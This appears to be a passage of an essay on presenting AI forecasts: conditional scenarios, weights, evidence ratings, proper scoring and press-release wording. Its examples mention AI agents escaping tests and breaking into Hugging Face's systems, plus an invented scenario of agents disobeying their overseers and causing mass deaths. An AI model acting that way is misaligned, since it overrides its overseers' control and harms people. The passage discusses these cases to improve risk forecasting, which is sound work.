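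5. Show the combined distribution, if there are weights and the scenarios cover every case. Readers can't work it out by averaging the ends of the ranges.

6. Rate the evidence separately from the probability, and write a traceable account of the judgement. The account should count independent sources, not results. Of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's audit of the public record, 52 came from one METR programme, and shared tasks and methods can give all 52 the same error. Forecasters should still publish estimates that rest on weak evidence, unlike the IPCC, whose final reports largely leave out statements with "very low" confidence, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025).

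7. Print a number beside every probability word. *AIS terminology proposal*, a post suggesting that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms, concedes that "virtually certain" can't separate 99.9% from 99.99%. Language models are another reason, because they now draft forecasts too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that the models it tested fell back on a narrow band of moderate words whatever the underlying probability was.

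8. Report the tails, as the chance of passing a threshold that matters to somebody. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest giving both sides of a frightening number, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people react differently to each.

9. Fix dates for revision and scoring. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI changes the economy in the late 2020s, so a forecast also needs a list of events that trigger an early revision. When the date comes, forecasters should write down a fresh estimate before looking at the old one, since Mastrandrea and colleagues note that estimates tend to stick to earlier values.

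### An economic claim, before and after

An institute announces:

> AI could bring the US economy growth of 2% to 10% a year.

Here is the same claim in the full format. Every number is invented.

> This is a forecast of average annual US GDP growth, after inflation, in 2031–2035. The three scenarios cover every case and differ in how many of a fixed sample of 1,000 freelance jobs AI can finish on 31 December 2030, to the client's satisfaction and for less than a person would charge.

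| Growth, % a year | Label | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: under 30% of the jobs | Conditional | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moderate: 30–80% | Conditional | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Rapid: over 80% | Conditional | 4.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| All scenarios combined | Unconditional | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

> On 1 December 2026, the institute's five forecasters gave the slow scenario a 50% probability, the moderate one 40% and the rapid one 10%. Growth above 10% is very unlikely (5%), and so is an economy that shrinks on average over the five years (2%). The evidence is medium for the slow and moderate scenarios, which resemble past decades, and limited for the rapid one, which resembles nothing on record. The annex lists the studies behind each median and the points on which the forecasters disagreed. The institute will revise the forecast every June and December, and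 within a month of AI finishing 30% of the jobs. It will score the scenario forecast in January 2031 and the growth forecast in 2036.

The original range turns out to run from the median of the slow scenario to the median of the rapid one. If growth follows a bell curve in each scenario, the chance that it falls below 2% is

0.5 × 50% + 0.4 × 21% + 0.1 × 4% ≈ 34%.

Growth would be between 2% and 10% only about 61% of the time, and otherwise it would almost always be below 2%. A reader who saw "2% to 10%" would probably assume that 2% was the worst case.

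The separate line for weights also lets a sceptic see which disagreements about them matter to the forecast. If someone raises the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 20% and lowers that of the slow scenario by the same 10 points, the combined median rises only from 2.5% to 2.8%, but the 90th percentile rises from 5.2% to 10%. The dispute therefore matters to officials who have to prepare for extremes, but not to those planning for the typical case.

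### A catastrophe claim, before and after

The second claim is shorter and vaguer:

> There is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

The rewritten version has to say first what the catastrophe is. These numbers are invented too.

> The event is that AI agents, acting against the instructions of the people responsible for them, cause more than a million deaths in a twelve-month period before 2041. The two scenarios, which together cover every case, are that AI agents do or do not complete month-long research projects without human help in a named public test by 31 December 2030.

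| Chance of the event | If safeguards stay as they were in 2026 | If governments require containment tests from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete the projects | 10% | 4% |
| Agents do not | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Both scenarios combined | About 3% | About 1.4% |

> Every figure here is conditional, because even the combined ones depend on what governments do. On 1 December 2026, a team of eight gave a 30% chance that agents complete the projects and a 70% chance that they do not. The team assumes that containment tests would not slow AI progress. With 2026 safeguards, the event is very unlikely (about 3%, or 1 in 30), which leaves about a 97% chance that it does not happen. The chance that such an event kills more than 800 million people is about 0.3% with the same safeguards. The evidence is limited and agreement is low. Before discussing the question, the eight members wrote down combined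 figures for 2026 safeguards that ran from 0.4% to 12%. The annex gives each member's reasons. The team will revise the forecast every three months, and after any serious incident in which AI agents escape a test. It will score its forecasts on the public test in January 2031, on the event in 2041, and on a nearer forecast of 70% that companies will report at least two more such escapes by the end of 2027.

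The combined figure for 2026 safeguards is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or 3.35%, which the team rounds because its members' estimates differ so widely. The original 10% was a sound forecast for capable agents and unchanged safeguards, but it had come to be stated without either condition.

A government deciding whether to require the tests needs to compare the two columns. An insurer, which doesn't make that decision, would want a single figure. If it thinks the tests have an even chance of becoming law, it can average the columns and get about 2.4%.

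The forecast about escapes is included because it can be scored soon. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that three conditions for loss of control coincided: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Forecasters can make near-term predictions about each of the three. A good record on those predictions would still be only indirect evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts of a million deaths, since a forecaster can be right about how often agents escape and wrong about how much harm they do afterwards.

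### A version for a press release

Few journalists will copy a table. The short version should therefore survive being cut, with each number in the same sentence as its condition:

> The institute expects US growth to average about 2.5% a year in 2031–2035, with an 80% chance that it falls between 1.0% and 5.2%. It gives a 10% chance that AI can do more than 80% of a sample of freelance jobs by the end of 2030, and in that case it expects growth to average about 10% a year. Evidence about such an economy is limited. The next update is in June 2027.

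> The team estimates that disobedient AI agents have about a 3% chance of killing more than a million people in a single year before 2041 if safeguards stay as they were in 2026, and about a 1.4% chance if governments require containment tests. The evidence is limited, and individual members' estimates ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

The headline should give the combined figure or no figure. Putting "10%" in the headline of the first release would undermine the text below it.

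The UN's release about the Hugging Face breach is a decent example to follow. Its title reports something that happened, and the text separates the incident from what more capable agents might do later. It adds that the panel isn't predicting a severe loss of control, but that uncertainty about this isn't evidence that AI will stay controllable. However, the release also says "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", with no condition or evidence rating, and that is the easiest line to quote.

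### How to score a forecast when only one scenario occurs

The usual tool for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. A scoring rule with this property, under which honesty pays best, is called *proper*.

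The forecasting platform Metaculus asks for one probability if a condition is met and another if it isn't, then scores only the one that applies and drops the other. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* uses the example of whether Alphabet's market value would be below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024, and at 44% if it didn't.

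Under this rule, forecasters still minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, but the incentive is weaker. A scenario with weight w contributes only w times the usual expected penalty. Someone who believes 10% but carelessly writes 30% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty for an ordinary question, but only 0.004 for a scenario with a 10% weight. Forecasters therefore have the least reason to think hard about unlikely scenarios, which are the ones that worry regulators most.

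In the growth example, suppose that the moderate scenario occurs and growth averages 4.0%. Three things can then get a score:

- The weights. Adding the squared errors over the three scenarios gives 0.5² + (1 − 0.4)² + 0.1² = 0.62. Someone who knew nothing and gave each scenario a third would score 0.67, so the institute did only slightly better than that.
- The moderate forecast. A quantile forecast has its own proper rule. If the outcome is above the stated quantile, the penalty is the gap times the quantile's level, and if it is below, the gap times one minus the level. For the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles the penalties are 0.1 × 2.6, 0.5 × 1.0 and 0.1 × 0.6, which add up to 0.82. The total means something only next to a rival's. One who had said 2.0%, 3.6% and 5.2% would score 0.52.
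- The combined forecast. The same rule applied to 1.0%, 2.5% and 5.2% gives 1.17.

The institute's forecast for rapid progress gets no score, however good or bad it was. Publishers can partly make up for this by asking many conditional questions. If they ask forty unrelated questions, each with a condition that has a 10% chance of being met, about four will get a score. They can also choose conditions that resolve within a year or two. Costa's packet includes another remedy, a *backtest*, in which forecasters freeze their method and data at a past date and compare the resulting predictions with what followed. Backtests work for trends in AI's abilities, but they can't test a forecast about an economy that has never existed.

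A forecast that depends on a policy can also mislead readers about the policy's effect, because governments may adopt the policy in response to danger. Suppose AI turns out to be dangerous in 20% of futures. Without containment tests, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% in those futures and 1% in the rest. The tests halve the risk in both cases, and governments impose them in 80% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the others. Two-thirds of the futures with tests are then dangerous, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 3.5% in futures with tests and 1.5% in futures without them. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compared them could wrongly conclude that the tests more than double the risk, when in fact they halve it.

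*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that are correct for what people observe from those that are correct for what would have happened under another action, and examines which kind each scoring rule rewards. Scoring only the branch that occurs checks only the first kind. The columns of the catastrophe table are meant as the second kind, so the team should make this clear in the wording of the condition, as in "if governments require the tests, however dangerous AI then looks".

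### Objections

The most common worry is false precision, since a table with twelve percentiles can suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has. But the usual alternative, a single figure with no interval, is often more precise. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that safety tests typically report their results this way. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the width of the statement to the evidence. An evaluator who isn't sure that a model has a 40% chance of giving inaccurate information can say 25–50%, which means at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than getting heads in one. The evaluator should then describe how strong the knowledge behind the range is. The worry is still partly justified, because a journalist can quote the 40% out of any table. Someone with no basis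 for a number should use the option of giving none and explain why.

Publishing a forecast can also change the policy it depends on, so the catastrophe table has a column for each policy. Sarma and colleagues want forecasts built this way for another reason, which is that officials who see only a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether their actions would change it. Separate columns don't remove the problem, because a policy could change the weights. The catastrophe example uses the same weights in both columns, which assumes that containment tests don't affect the pace of AI progress, but a government might require them partly to slow it down. The team states this assumption so that readers can reject it.

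AI companies know most about their own models and have the most to lose from an alarming forecast. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about, but accept that the companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI is doing. That suggests companies should publish measurements and outsiders should set the probabilities. If a company insists on giving its own probability, an outside reviewer's estimate should appear on the next line, because a regulator would learn more from seeing that the two were, say, 0.5% and 3% than from seeing either one alone.

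Companies could also show where their doubts lie. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) looks for a way to put a number on how confident anyone can be in its main claim. The example is the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which splits in two: the model wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks, and it wouldn't make new kinds of attack possible. A developer who is 95% sure of each part may be only 90% sure of the whole. (This confidence is a probability, unlike the IPCC's, so a company should say which of the two it means.)

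Most of this format adds little work. It asks forecasters for nine numbers per outcome, three percentiles in each of three scenarios, and Karger and colleagues' survey already asked for eight. The publisher can calculate the combined distribution from those numbers and the scenario weights. The traceable account takes more work because it needs expert time, and few people will read it. A small group could write one only for its headline number. Anyone without time for that can still label and date the number, which takes almost no effort.

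The last objection is that AI has no body with the IPCC's authority to require a common format, though it does have the beginnings of one. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and people have often compared it with the IPCC (United Nations University, 2025). In its preliminary report, the panel says that researchers can't yet tell whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across the economy, and that forecasts diverge because their assumptions differ about adoption and new kinds of work (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its next steps are consultations and briefs on urgent topics, and they don't include a common scale for uncertainty. The panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027 (UN, 2026), would be the natural place for one.

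Authority would also have drawbacks. Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that a broad membership wins political support but slows the work, and that requiring peer-reviewed research excludes what companies know about their newest models. It recommends several complementary efforts instead of one. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take on part of the task, drawing on lessons from the IPCC, but acknowledges that most AI researchers have never worked on building a consensus.

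A publisher can adopt a shared format without waiting for an institution to oversee it, and research funders, journals and forecasting platforms could ask for it. An institution would make forecasts easier to compare, so that "limited evidence" means the same thing from one group as from another, and would add outside criticism. A small publisher can get some of that criticism by asking two people who disagree with it to write down their own weights, and publishing those too.

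### What has been tried and what has been tested

Software already supports the less familiar parts of this format. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* explains that forecasters on Metaculus can enter a whole probability distribution for each branch of a condition. The condition must be a yes-or-no question, so three scenarios need two questions, and forecasters never enter a forecast for the middle scenario directly. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* documents a commercial tool that takes the outcome and the condition as separate inputs and shows both branches side by side.

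Evidence that the items help readers is much thinner:

| Item | Who does part of it | Evidence that it helps readers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on numbers | Karger and colleagues | None for labels; disclaimers on scenarios have a poor record |
| Observable scenarios | Karger and colleagues; OECD, partly | Reasoned only |
| Same quantiles in each scenario | Metaculus | Reasoned only |
| Weights on their own line | Karger and colleagues | Reasoned only |
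| Combined distribution | Karger and colleagues | The arithmetic is certain; its effect on readers is untested |
| Separate evidence rating | IPCC | Tested, with a warning: even IPCC experts let it shift the probability |
| Numbers beside words | IPCC, partly | Tested in many countries; it helps, but most readers still miss the official range |
| Tails | IPCC | Reasoned only |
| Revision and scoring dates | Metaculus; Costa | Proper scoring rests on proof; the rest is reasoned |

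Nobody has tested the nine items together, and a long table could put off the readers it is meant to help. A ministry or think tank could test the format in a week. It would send one group on a mailing list the sentence about growth of 2% to 10% and another group the full version, then ask everyone for the chance that growth exceeds 10% and the chance that it falls below 2%. The full version gives the first chance (5%) and implies the second (about 34%). A third group could get the press release, which might inform readers nearly as well in about a third of the space.
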